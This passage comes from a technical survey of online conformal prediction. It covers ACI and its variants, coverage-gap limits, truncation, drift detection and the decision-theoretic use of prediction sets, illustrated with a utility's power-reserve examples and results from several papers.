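The benchmark is questionable, though, because the fixed half-width of 2 MW stays short when errors grow only by missing the outcome on nearly all volatile days. An engineer who most needs a warning on those days would not want to use it. The result rules out a general proof that sets stay short by this standard, but it doesn't show that ACI's wider ranges on volatile days are a mistake.

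### What extra misses can buy

A method can keep its intervals short on every sequence if it is allowed to exceed the target number of misses. Srinivas's algorithm takes as inputs α, the number of rounds T, the smallest length worth distinguishing, and a factor μ greater than 3. It keeps one interval until that interval has missed more than αT of the outcomes so far. It then finds the shortest interval with at most αT misses to date and stretches it by the factor μ around its centre. Its intervals are never longer than μ times the benchmark or μ times the smallest length, whichever is larger.

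After an initial period, each replacement makes the interval at least (μ−1)/2 times as long. With μ = 5, the length at least doubles, so the interval can grow from a thousandth of the full range to the full range in at most about ten replacements. Each interval can add about αT misses. Including those from the initial period, the total is limited to about 13 times the target. With a 99% coverage target and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,300 misses instead of 100. With a 90% target, the limit exceeds the number of rounds, so it is useless. Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do much better, even if it makes random choices or uses sets that are not intervals.

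If the data are exchangeable, the trade-off almost disappears. A version of the same algorithm with no stretching uses intervals no longer than the benchmark, apart from a negligible term and the minimum length. After T rounds, its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most a constant times √(log T/T). For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3 percentage points times the constant.

Srinivas proves that no algorithm can have both short intervals on every sequence and this near-perfect performance on exchangeable data. If a method keeps its average interval length within a fixed factor of the benchmark on every sequence, then on some i.i.d. sequence it must exceed the target number of misses by a factor that grows as the target miss rate and the minimum length shrink.

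Guarantees for arbitrary data and for i.i.d. data conflict because they call for different responses to early misses. On arbitrary data, a short interval that has missed half of the early outcomes might still turn out to be the best one if later outcomes are less variable, so the algorithm must keep using it until it reaches the allowed number of misses. On i.i.d. data, the early misses already show that the interval is too short, and continuing to use it only adds more. Ordinary regret involves no such conflict, since the same √T rate is essentially the best possible on both kinds of data.

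### More information in each update

Real data are rarely as hostile as these examples, and a method can often shorten its sets by using information that ACI ignores. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, add the distance between the score and the threshold to ACI's rule:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η[eₜ − α + (Sₜ − qₜ) f′(Sₜ − qₜ)].

The function f is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and f′ is its slope. With the curve used in the experiments, the extra term is zero when the score equals the threshold. It reaches about 0.22 when the score is 1.5 units higher and then fades, so a single extreme outcome has little extra effect. After a success, the term has the same size but the opposite sign. At a 90% target, it can raise the upward push after a miss from 0.9 to 1.12 and the downward push after a success from 0.1 to 0.32. The rule therefore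 mainly helps sets that are much too wide narrow faster.

This speed weakens the coverage guarantee. One theorem in the paper limits misses to one in any ten consecutive rounds at a 90% target, but it requires a step more than 20 times the largest possible score. For the utility, that is over 4,000 MW, so each miss would lead to nine days of ranges that include every possible outcome. Another theorem allows any step size, but its bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as the record grows. With scores between 0 and 1, a step of 0.05 and the curve from the experiments, that term alone is about 26 percentage points. Observed coverage was still within one percentage point of the target.

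*Distribution-informed Online Conformal Prediction* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces conformal optimistic prediction (COP), which uses recent scores to anticipate the next one. COP keeps a hidden threshold, updates it with ACI's rule, and computes the share of the last 100 scores that this threshold would have covered. If the share is above the target, COP shows the user a slightly lower threshold than the hidden one, and if it is below, a slightly higher one. With a step of 10 MW, a 90% target and the paper's default settings, a share of 96% lowers the half-width by 0.3 MW, and a share of 60% raises it by 1.5 MW.

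The hidden threshold still tracks the misses of the ranges that users see, so the summing argument for ACI needs only a small change. With scores between 0 and 1, a step of 0.05 and the default settings, the bound on excess misses rises from 21 to about 25. This bound holds even if recent scores predict the next one poorly. With suitable shrinking steps, COP's threshold also converges to the right quantile on i.i.d. data with a continuous distribution.

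The paper also gives a joint bound on regret and coverage, which shrinks as the method predicts the slope of the next loss more accurately. This bound constrains coverage only weakly, because it multiplies the miss rate's excess over α by only 0.01 at these settings, and negative regret can offset that term. The separate coverage bound is therefore the more useful guarantee.

Both papers report tests at a 90% coverage target. The table shows average set widths, and observed coverage was between 89.5% and 90.7% in every case. AR is a simple model that forecasts each value from the previous three.

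| Data and forecasting model | Gradient descent | Error-quantified | COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shares, Prophet | 55.15 | 47.00 | 39.86 |
| Amazon shares, AR | 19.10 | 17.12 | 17.09 |
| Google shares, Prophet | 57.60 | 56.06 | 49.72 |
| Google shares, AR | 33.76 | 19.95 | 19.87 |
| Electricity demand, Prophet | 0.433 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| Delhi temperature, AR | 6.82 | 6.39 | 5.85 |

The error-quantified method and COP also scaled their steps to the recent range of the scores, which may explain part of their gain over gradient descent. Neither method always gave the narrowest sets. On electricity demand with Prophet forecasts, the PID controller's sets had an average width of 0.207, about half of COP's, because its scorecaster used extra data such as demand in a neighbouring state. On Amazon's shares, replacing Prophet with AR cut the width of gradient descent's sets by almost two thirds,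 more than any change of update rule did.

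## How much accuracy at each moment does guaranteed coverage cost?

A forecaster who knew the exact distribution of the utility's errors would have 90% coverage every day, but the number of misses would still stray from its target by chance. A strict limit on how far it strays would force the forecaster to give some days the wrong coverage. Gui and colleagues showed that, on i.i.d. data, a limit that lets the excess of misses grow like √T or faster does not change the rate at which errors in coverage accumulate. Any tighter limit makes them accumulate faster.

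### The cumulative coverage gap

Let pₜ be the probability, given the past, that the outcome of round t is a miss. The cumulative coverage gap over T rounds is the expected value of

|p₁ − α| + … + |p_T − α|.

Suppose the utility's errors are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 200 MW, so a half-width of 180 MW covers 90% of days. Half-widths of 170 MW and 190 MW cover 85% and 95% of days, respectively. Each adds 0.05 to the gap, because deviations in opposite directions don't cancel.

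In the average coverage they do cancel, so the average can't be further from its target than the gap divided by T. A gap of 100 over 10,000 rounds, for example, keeps the expected number of misses between 900 and 1,100. (The observed number also varies by chance around its expected value.)

The converse is false. The method that alternates between "any value at all" and the empty set is a counterexample. With a 90% target, it misses 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds, exactly the target rate, but its gap is 2α(1−α)T = 1,800.

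A small gap doesn't guarantee informative sets either. In an example adapted from Liang and colleagues, the utility divides the range of possible peaks into 10 MW strips and keeps the first 9 MW of each. Unless the distribution of peaks is very uneven, the resulting set covers about 90% of outcomes every day but gives no information about the peak. A threshold on the absolute error can't produce such a set, because it always gives a single interval.

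Split conformal prediction has a small gap on i.i.d. data. At a 90% target, its coverage after t rounds is about 0.24/√t from the target on average, which adds up to a gap of roughly 50 over 10,000 rounds. Gui and colleagues prove that its gap is at most 3√T if the scores have no ties. They also prove that no method can guarantee slower growth than √T for all such distributions, because every method has to estimate the right threshold from the data.

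### Why a tight limit disturbs a perfect forecaster

A long-run coverage guarantee with constants κ and β keeps the excess of misses between −κT^(1−β) and κT^(1−β) at every time T. The table shows how the best possible gap grows under this limit, with κ = 1:

| β | Largest excess after 10,000 rounds | Growth of the best possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | √T |
| 0.5 | 100 | √T |
| 0.7 | 16 | T^0.7 |
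| 1 | 1 | T |

Gui and colleagues call the change at β = ½ a phase transition, and it comes from the size of chance fluctuations. A perfect forecaster misses each round with probability α, independently of other rounds, so its number of misses has a standard deviation of √(α(1−α)T), which is 30 for α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. A limit of 631 is 21 standard deviations away, so it almost never constrains the perfect forecaster. A limit of 16 is about half a standard deviation away, so the perfect forecaster would be outside it after 10,000 rounds about 60% of the time.

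The strictest case shows why no design can avoid the loss of accuracy. With κ and β both equal to 1, the excess must stay between −1 and 1, so it can't change by more than 2 over any stretch of rounds. Over 280 rounds, a perfect forecaster's excess rises or falls by 4 on average. A method that stays within this limit must therefore differ from the perfect forecaster at least twice in every 280 rounds on average, where differing means that one misses and the other succeeds. For the perfect forecaster that most resembles the method, the expected number of these differences equals the method's cumulative coverage gap. The gap is therefore at least 70 after 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T.

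For β between ½ and 1, the proof divides the T rounds into about T^(2β−1) stretches of about T^(2−2β) rounds each. Over each stretch, a perfect forecaster's excess moves by about T^(1−β), which is just more than the limit allows. The forced differences across all the stretches therefore add up to about T^β.

This loss of accuracy is separate from the loss due to learning. A method given the distribution would avoid the √T term from estimating the threshold, but would still have a gap of order T^β whenever β is at least ½.

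### Truncated split conformal prediction

The method that achieves the best possible rate is simple. It runs split conformal prediction, keeps a tally of the excess, and intervenes only when the next outcome could break the limit:

1. If a miss would push the excess above κt^(1−β), it states an unlimited range, which makes a miss impossible.
2. If a success would push the excess below −κt^(1−β), it states the empty set, which makes a miss certain.
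3. Otherwise, it uses the split conformal range.

With κ = 1 and β = 0.7, the limit on day 10,000 is about 15.8. If the excess is 15.3, another miss would raise it to 16.2, so the utility announces "any value at all". If the excess is −15.8, a success would lower it to −15.9, so the utility announces an empty range. Split conformal prediction keeps recording every score, including those from days when the method overrides its range. The two rules can't conflict as long as κ is at least ½.

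The empty sets are deliberate misses. After covering too many peaks, the utility withholds a range that it could easily have given. No user would want this on the day itself, and the utility does it only to meet the lower limit on the number of misses.

A strict limit leads to frequent interventions. With κ and β equal to 1 and a 90% target, even a perfect forecaster would have to give unlimited ranges in about 31% of rounds and empty sets in about 3.4%. Over 10,000 rounds, roughly 340 of the 1,000 misses would be deliberate, and the gap would be about 610. But if β is below ½, the expected number of interventions on a perfect forecaster is finite, even over an endless record.

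The proof that truncation achieves the best rate compares split conformal prediction with a perfect forecaster and truncates both. Truncation at most doubles the number of rounds in which their records of misses differ, so it at most doubles the accuracy lost to learning. The only other loss comes from truncating the perfect forecaster, and it is of order T^β when β is at least ½.

Gui and colleagues tested the method in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds each, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 90% target and κ = 0.5. Every run kept excess misses within the limit in every round. With β at 0.3, truncation added almost nothing to the gap of ordinary split conformal prediction. With β at 0.5 and 0.7, the added gap grew roughly as √T and T^0.7 respectively, as predicted. At the end of the runs with β at 0.7, the limit was about 21 excess misses, while the number of misses by a perfect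 forecaster would have had a standard deviation of 150.

### ACI under the same guarantee

ACI with steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)) meets the same kind of limit, but its gap grows like T^((1+β)/2) if the score density has positive lower and upper bounds. For every β between 0 and 1, the gap grows faster than the best possible rate. With β = 0.7 and 10,000 rounds, the growth rates give 2,512 for ACI and 631 for truncated split conformal prediction.

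Those figures leave out constants, so they are not estimates of the actual gaps. For evenly spread errors and steps of t^(−0.3), a standard approximation for gradient descent puts ACI's gap at roughly 500 over 10,000 rounds. Split conformal prediction has a gap of about 50 before truncation.

ACI's larger gap comes from adjusting the threshold after every outcome, whether or not the limit is close. On i.i.d. data, the threshold varies around the right value by an amount proportional to √ηₜ. With the utility's fixed step of 10 MW and errors evenly spread from 0 to 200 MW, the half-width would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 MW around 180 MW. Coverage would be off by almost 4 percentage points on an average day, no matter how long the record is.

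In the simulations, Gui and colleagues compared the methods under the same guarantees, with κ = 2 and β at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. ACI's gap grew faster in all three cases, even though ACI started at exactly the right threshold.

I.i.d. data are the best case for split conformal prediction, however. Suppose the utility's errors grow and the split conformal range covers only 60% of days because it is still based on years of smaller errors. The excess soon reaches its upper limit. After that, the method can miss on only about 10% of days, so it must give an unlimited range on about three days out of four. ACI would instead widen its ranges to fit the larger errors. Truncation still keeps the number of misses within its limit after such a change, but most of the ranges are uninformative. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine a strict limit with informative sets under drift.

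### Limiting only the excess misses

For safety, missing too often matters more than missing too rarely. A utility that misses too often may run short of power, while one that misses too rarely only pays for unneeded reserve. In an appendix, Gui and colleagues let the two sides of the limit have different exponents, b for the upper limit and d for the lower one. The best possible gap then grows like √T or T^min(b,d), whichever is faster, so only the looser side can affect the growth rate.

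Limiting only excess misses corresponds to setting d = 0 and making the lower limit so loose that no sequence can break it. The smaller exponent is then 0, and the gap grows like √T even if b = 1. The utility can therefore promise that its misses will never exceed the target by more than one on any data sequence, without raising the rate at which its coverage errors accumulate on i.i.d. data.

This is because an upper limit alone lets the excess drift downwards freely. After a run of successes lowers it, the method need not intervene again until chance brings it back up to the limit. Under a two-sided limit, the excess keeps reaching one bound or the other.

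A one-sided limit produces a much smaller gap than a two-sided limit. Suppose a perfect forecaster has a 90% target and its excess may not rise above 1. Over 10,000 rounds, this limit prevents about 24 misses on average. An unlimited range prevents a miss only one time in ten, so preventing 24 misses takes about 240 unlimited ranges, or 2.4% of the total. The gap is about 24, compared with 610 for the two-sided limit, and the forecaster never misses deliberately.

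An upper limit on misses does not ensure that the ranges are informative, because a method that always gives an unlimited range meets it. Whether the ranges are useful depends on the method that the limit interrupts. UP-OCP has the opposite asymmetry, which is undesirable for safety, because its misses can run well above the target but hardly below it.

In *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, Mingrui Liu (2026) measured how much larger the prediction sets must be under an even stricter upper limit on misses. At every time t, the number of misses so far may not exceed αt, rounded down. One example is a factory inspection that lists the possible faults for each part. If the true fault is not on the list, the factory must correct the omission at once, and it receives the resources for one correction every ten parts. It can save unused resources but not borrow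 future ones, so the first nine lists must include every possible fault.

Liu compares the total set size with that of the best method without the limit, on i.i.d. data and under conditions on how set size varies with coverage. Even a method that knows the distribution needs some extra size, and the amount depends on when someone measures it:

- At a final round known in advance, the expected extra size can be as low as order log T. The method can plan to have used all its allowed misses by then, though its sets may be larger than necessary along the way.
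- If the expected extra size must stay low at every time, the best possible order is T^(1/3).
- If the measure is the worst moment of each run, chosen afterwards, chance variation in set size also counts, and the order is √T.

The T^(1/3) rate comes from the size of the reserve. A reserve of L unused misses increases total set size in proportion to L, because each unused miss means that some set was larger than necessary. With a smaller reserve, the method must change its coverage more sharply when misses occur, which adds about T/L² to total set size over T rounds. The two increases balance when L is about T^(1/3). Set size is less sensitive than the coverage gap because it grows with the square of each deviation. Being off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds adds 100 to the gap, but the squared deviations add up to only 1.

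In tests on California house prices, ACI without a hard limit exceeded the allowed number of misses in every run, by up to 12. Liu then added a guard that output the full range whenever another miss could break the limit. The guard eliminated the violations and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one forecasting model and 4.1% with another. Liu's own method, which keeps a reserve instead of waiting until the limit is close, produced intervals 1.3% to 1.8% shorter than those of guarded ACI. These tests used the data in random order, so they don't show how much the guard would lengthen intervals under drift.

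### When the distribution drifts

Liang and colleagues give up guarantees on arbitrary sequences and study how small the gap can be when the data are independent but their distribution changes at unknown times. Their method, DriftOCP, re-estimates the threshold at scheduled times and restarts whenever it finds strong evidence in the record that coverage is off target.

DriftOCP divides time into blocks of 3, 9, 27, 81 rounds and so on. At the end of each block, it sets the threshold to the (1−α)-quantile of that block's scores alone. After every outcome, it also looks back over the current block. For every stretch of n rounds that ends with the latest one, it computes

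|number covered − (1−α)n| / √n.

If this exceeds a limit σ for any stretch, DriftOCP declares a drift and restarts with a block of three rounds. It keeps the old threshold for those rounds because no better one is available yet.

Dividing by √n puts stretches of different lengths on the same scale, because chance fluctuations in the count grow like √n. Checking every starting point matters when coverage is first too high and then too low. The two errors might cancel over the whole block, but the low coverage would still show up in a stretch that contains only the second part.

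In the experiments, σ was 4. With a 90% target, and ignoring chance, the time to an alarm after a change in coverage is:

| Coverage after the change | Rounds until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 50% | About 100 |
| 80% | About 1,600 |
| 100% | About 1,600 |

Large coverage failures trigger an alarm quickly, but ranges that have become too wide can go unnoticed for a long time. The wait may be shorter because the end of a block also prompts a new estimate. A lower σ would speed up detection but cause more false alarms, each triggering a restart that discards a good threshold. The first new estimate after a restart is the largest of only three scores, which covers 75% of outcomes on average.

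If the distribution changes abruptly N times, DriftOCP's gap grows no faster than √((N+1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. Restarting split conformal prediction at each change would give the same rate, because each of the N+1 segments has about T/(N+1) rounds and a gap of about √(T/(N+1)), which add up to √((N+1)T). With two changes in 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 173, compared with 100 for no change.

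For gradual drift, Liang and colleagues measure the largest difference between the distribution functions of each pair of consecutive scores and add these differences to get V. The gap is then at most of order √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term comes from choosing how many past scores to use. A threshold based on the last w scores has an estimation error of about 1/√w and a further error of about wV/T because the scores are out of date. The two errors are equal when w is about (T/V)^(2/3), which gives an error of about (V/T)^(1/3) per round. Over 10,000 rounds with V = 1, this adds up to about 464.

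Liang and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for all methods that choose a threshold from past scores, including those given N or V in advance. DriftOCP doesn't need N, V or T in advance. But the constants in the proof are far from practical. It sets σ to 24√(log 4τ), where τ is the round in which the current block began. For a block that starts in round 10,000, σ is 78, and even 7,500 consecutive misses would not trigger an alarm. The experiments therefore support the choice of σ = 4 better than the theorem does.

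These experiments used a fixed forecasting model and 10,000 rounds of simulated data. In three settings the noise jumped twice, grew steadily or stayed constant, and in a fourth the forecasts became increasingly biased. ACI's best step size differed between settings. Large fixed steps reacted quickly to changes but made the threshold erratic in stable periods, while small or shrinking steps lagged after a jump. DriftOCP's gap was comparable to that of ACI with the best step size for each setting, chosen in hindsight.

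In the simulation, the researchers could estimate coverage at each moment, which isn't possible with a real record. They drew 500 fresh outcomes for every round and counted how many fell inside the range. Because of sampling noise, even a perfect forecaster would have had a measured gap of about 107, so the true differences between the best methods are proportionally larger than the measured ones.

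A second version, DriftOCP-full, also retrains the forecasting model as data arrive. It achieves similar rates if no single training example has much influence on the forecasts. In tests where the model's inputs shifted abruptly, it produced narrower intervals and steadier coverage over 100-round windows than DriftOCP with a fixed model.

Neither version guarantees long-run coverage on arbitrary data. If errors grew every day, both would fail to maintain coverage, as split conformal prediction does, however often they restarted. Truncation works with any underlying method, so a utility could truncate DriftOCP's ranges to put an upper limit on excess misses for every sequence. However, the √T result for truncation applies only to i.i.d. data.

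### Thresholds that follow recent errors

Successive errors are often related even when the underlying process is stable. If a cold spell lasts a week, a large error on Monday makes a large error on Tuesday more likely. The half-width needed for 90% coverage then changes from day to day, so no constant half-width can give 90% coverage every day.

Areces, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*, let the threshold depend on recent scores. In the simplest version,

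qₜ = a × Sₜ₋₁ + c,

and gradient descent on the pinball loss adjusts both a and c. With a = 0.8 and c = 20 MW, an error of 30 MW yesterday gives a half-width of 44 MW today, and an error of 90 MW gives 92 MW. Longer versions use several past scores.

Updating c by the same rule as ACI's threshold preserves the long-run guarantee, because the summing argument still limits excess misses on any sequence of bounded scores, even if past errors don't help predict the next one.

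Coverage at each moment also converges to 1−α if the right quantile is a linear function of the past scores, the steps shrink at a suitable rate, and the density of the scores near the quantile meets certain conditions. The data need not be independent or come from one unchanging distribution. If the quantile isn't linear, this result doesn't apply. For data that settle into a stable long-run pattern, Areces and colleagues prove that coverage then approaches the coverage of the best linear rule, which may differ from 90% on a given day.

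The step size involves the same tradeoff as in ACI. When the steps shrink almost as fast as 1/t, the coefficients converge quickly, but the long-run coverage bound becomes useless.

Areces and colleagues tested the method on electricity demand in Texas and registered their design and settings before the data existed. The test covered about 5,000 five-minute forecasts between 18 December 2024 and 4 January 2025, with a 90% target. They tuned the competing methods on the test data, which gave those methods an advantage.

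| Method | Average set size | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold, fixed step | 691 | 29.1 |
| PID controller | 779 | 42.3 |
| Gradient descent on a single threshold | 978 | 59.1 |
| ACI, original form | 1,118 | 76.6 |

All the methods covered at least 88% of outcomes. The linear threshold produced sets 11% smaller than the PID controller's, its closest competitor among the existing methods, and had 31% lower pinball loss. The test couldn't measure coverage at each moment, but such a large drop in loss at similar coverage suggests that its thresholds were much closer to the right quantile from one forecast to the next.

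The gain depends on how predictable the errors are. In Texas, the correlation between one score and the next was 0.94. For Microsoft's share returns, it was 0.95 with the Prophet model, and the linear threshold again produced smaller sets than its competitors. With a better forecasting model, the correlation fell to 0.19 and the advantage disappeared.

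## Which guarantee does a decision-maker need?

The right guarantee depends on how much harm an error does. If the harm grows with the size of the error, low pinball regret keeps the harm low. If every miss does the same large amount of harm, the number of misses matters more. If errors do far more harm on some days than on others, neither guarantee is enough in its usual form.

### Costs that grow with the error

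Suppose the electricity utility holds reserve capacity above its forecast peak. The score S is the demand above the forecast, or zero if demand is lower, and the threshold q is the reserve. Each megawatt of unused reserve costs $10, and each megawatt of shortfall costs $190 in emergency purchases. The day's cost is

- $190 × (S − q) if the reserve was too small,
- $10 × (q − S) if it was large enough.

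Dividing both prices by their sum, $200, gives 0.95 and 0.05, so the cost is $200 times the pinball loss with α = 0.05. In general, if each unit of surplus costs c and each unit of shortfall costs d, the matching α is c/(c + d). A 95% target therefore suits a user for whom a shortfall costs 19 times as much as an equal surplus, and a 99% target suits one for whom it costs 99 times as much.

For this utility, decision regret against the best fixed reserve is $200 times pinball regret. The earlier regret bound for gradient descent, an average of 2 MW per day over 10,000 days, therefore equals $400 per day.

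The utility does not need 95% coverage for its own sake. On i.i.d. data, the best fixed reserve covers 95% of days only because of the prices. A method that follows a pattern in demand can fall slightly short every day and still have a lower total cost than the best fixed reserve, in which case the utility should prefer it.

### Costs that are the same for every miss

Now suppose that any demand above the reserve trips a protective switch and costs $100,000, whether the excess is 1 MW or 100 MW. A coverage bound then limits the total cost. At a 5% target, the 500 misses allowed in 10,000 days cost $50 million, and ACI with a step of 10 MW can exceed that by at most 21 misses, or $2.1 million.

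Low pinball regret gives no such protection. In the earlier example, where the reserve is 98 MW and the error is always 100 MW, regret at the prices above is only $380 per day, but with the switch the utility pays $100,000 every day.

A flat cost per miss doesn't by itself justify any particular miss rate. Suppose the scores are evenly spread between 0 and 200 MW, unused reserve costs $10 per megawatt, and a miss costs $1,900. The best reserve is 190 MW, which covers 95% of days, because one more megawatt would raise the expected cost of unused reserve by $9.50 and lower the expected cost of misses by the same amount. If the scores are spread between 0 and 400 MW instead, the best reserve is still 190 MW, but it covers only 47.5% of days. With costs proportional to the error, 95% is right for every distribution. A coverage target suits flat costs mainly when the number of misses has a fixed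 limit, for example because a regulator sets one or the equipment can survive only a certain number.

### Misses on the costliest days

Both calculations assume the same prices every day. Suppose that 5 days out of 100 are freezing, and a miss on one of them costs $1 million because homes lose their heating. On the 95 mild days, a miss costs $10,000. A method with exactly five misses meets a 5% target in all of these cases:

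| When the five misses happen | Total cost |
|---|---|
| On mild days only | $50,000 |
| On random days | $297,500 on average |
| On the freezing days | $5 million |

The worst case is also likely, since a threshold that has adjusted to mild days tends to be too low when a freeze begins. Ordinary pinball regret doesn't distinguish the cases either, because it weights a megawatt of shortfall the same every day.

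The utility could weight each adjustment by what a miss would cost that day. If wₜ is this cost as a fraction of the largest one, the update becomes

q(t+1) = q(t) + η wₜ(eₜ − α).

The summing argument then limits the total cost of the misses instead of their number. Here, 5% of the cost of missing every day is $297,500, and the total can exceed that by at most (B + η)/η times the largest single cost. With a step of 10 MW, that margin is $21 million, so 100 days are far too few for the guarantee to be useful.

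### Adjusting caution directly

If the aim is to limit losses, a method can skip the prediction set altogether. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, let a single number λ set how bold the decisions are and adjust it after each realised loss ℓₜ, which lies between 0 and 1:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓₜ).

Here ε is the average loss the user will accept. The update has the same form as risk control for prediction sets, but λ can control any family of decisions, such as the speed of a conveyor belt.

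The guarantee requires a sufficiently cautious setting to exist. There must be a value λ_safe and a number K such that K rounds in a row at or below λ_safe have an average loss of at most ε, whatever happens. Allowing K rounds instead of one makes room for systems that can't change course at once. For every t from K onwards,

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

The same summing argument as for ACI gives a total loss of εt + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/η, so the total can exceed εt by a lot only if λ has fallen far. λ falls by at most η per round. Over K rounds at or below λ_safe, the average loss is at most ε, so λ ends no lower than it started. Therefore λ never drops below λ_safe − Kη. With λ₁ = 0.5, λ_safe = 0, η = 0.05 and K = 5, the average loss exceeds ε by at most 15/t, or 1.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

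The assumption that a safe action always exists is harder to meet than its counterpart for prediction sets, where the set of all outcomes always contains the true one. A robot may have no safe action, since people can walk into it even when it stands still.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowded area, using real pedestrian movements from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The robot's planner weighed progress towards the goal against distance from people's predicted positions. The controller adjusted the weight on distance, aiming to keep the robot an average of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

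| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Avoids ACI's prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | Yes | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Controller, smallest step | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Controller, three larger steps | 16.2–17.4 s | No | 1.1–1.3 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | No | 2.3 m | 6.3 m |

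The controller was faster than ACI because it responded only to people who came near the robot. ACI enlarged its prediction sets after any wrong prediction, even about a distant pedestrian, and large sets left the robot no path. The robot then stopped, and pedestrians sometimes ran into it.

The controller's quick reaction helped it avoid collisions. The guarantee itself doesn't explain why there were none, because the planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres, twice the target, and still hit someone. This evidence comes from a single scene.

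In a second simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and was allowed to fail on at most 5% of grasps. At speed λ, between 0 and 1, it attempted 10√λ items per round on average and failed on a fraction 0.2λ of them. The fastest permissible speed was therefore 0.25, which gave about 4.75 successful grasps per round, compared with 8 at full speed, where 20% of grasps failed. The controller did as well as a method that used that permissible speed from the start, even though it didn't know these formulas. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the limit.

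The third simulation covered five years of hourly share trading and limited the sum of all losing trades to 25% per year. The controller kept to the limit whether its predictions were slightly informative or slightly misleading. With informative predictions, only a strategy that traded on every prediction earned more, and that strategy broke the limit. ACI's conservative trading kept its losses far below the limit but also reduced its gains. The theorem does not guarantee any profit, and never trading would also satisfy the limit.

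### Prediction sets for a cautious user

Prediction sets still have a strong justification for one kind of user, considered in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025). This user wants to choose an action and the highest possible v such that the payoff is at least v with probability 1−α. In finance, the highest such v is called the value at risk.

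If this user knows only a prediction set with coverage 1−α, the best rule is max-min. The user finds each action's worst payoff over the outcomes in the set and takes the action whose worst payoff is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, no other rule based on the set does better in the worst case over all distributions consistent with its coverage. Their main example uses these payoffs for chest X-rays:

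| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "healthy" and "COVID-19", the worst payoffs of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The doctor orders more tests because that action has the highest worst payoff, and the payoff is at least 4 whenever the set contains the true condition.

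A second theorem shows that this user can do as well with a well-chosen set as with the full distribution. Someone with the full distribution would pick the best action and the payoff level v that it reaches with probability 1−α. The set of all outcomes for which that action yields at least v therefore contains the true outcome with probability 1−α, and applying max-min to this set guarantees at least v. However, the right set depends on the payoffs, and thresholding a single score doesn't always produce it.

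The result assumes that the user knows the payoffs and cares only about the payoff level reached with probability 1−α. That probability is an average over cases, so it need not hold for each patient. The finite-sample version also requires exchangeable data. The result also assumes that the action does not affect the outcome, as a treatment might. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to actions that do affect the outcome, using a separate set for each action.

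Part of the result also holds for arbitrary sequences. Whenever a set contains the outcome, the max-min action achieves at least its worst-case utility over that set. With ACI's sets, utility therefore falls below this level no more often than the sets miss the outcome, although the level may be low when the sets are large.

Kiyani and colleagues compared their set-based method with best response, which takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to a probability forecast. Even with forecasts calibrated for these decisions, best response chose "no action" for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. The set-based method with α = 0.02 did so for under 10%, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower.

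Some of this difference comes from the payoff table. If a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, "no action" has a higher expected payoff than more tests until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. Anyone who finds that threshold reckless can lower the payoff for a missed case. Changing it from 0 to −50 lowers the threshold to about 9%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for prediction sets when users can't assign a payoff to a disaster than when they can.

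### How bad a miss can be

The max-min rule ignores every outcome outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the largest expected loss that is consistent with the set's coverage. For a given action, this is

worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. Suppose α is 0.05 and the utility has two plans. Plan A costs at most $10,000 if the peak is in the range and $1 million if it isn't. Plan B costs at most $15,000 and $20,000 respectively. Max-min selects plan A. By the formula, plan A comes to $59,500 and plan B to $15,250, so the utility should choose plan B.

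*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps the average size of the worst losses, for example the worst 5%, at or below a target in the long run, even for arbitrary loss sequences. Unlike a miss count, this average rises when the same number of failures become more severe. The method's margin of extra caution shrinks like 1/√T.

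A low average failure rate over all decisions can also hide a high failure rate for one action. If 5% of promises fail overall and 10% of patients are assigned "no action", the promise could fail for half of those patients. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives guarantees that hold separately for each action.

### Forecasts for unknown users

A weather service doesn't know its users' loss functions, so it can't build a prediction set for each user. It can publish the probability of a storm and let each user choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

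Forecasts with a good average score can still mislead some users. Suppose storms come every day in one half of the year and on 10% of days in the other. A service that forecasts 100% in the stormy half and 0% in the other has a mean squared error of 0.05, far better than the 0.2475 it would get by always forecasting the yearly average of 55%. Now suppose a user can pay 5 a day for protection against storm damage of 100. Following the forecasts costs 5 per day in the stormy half and an average of 10 per day in the other, or 7.5 per day over the year, while buying protection every day costs only 5.

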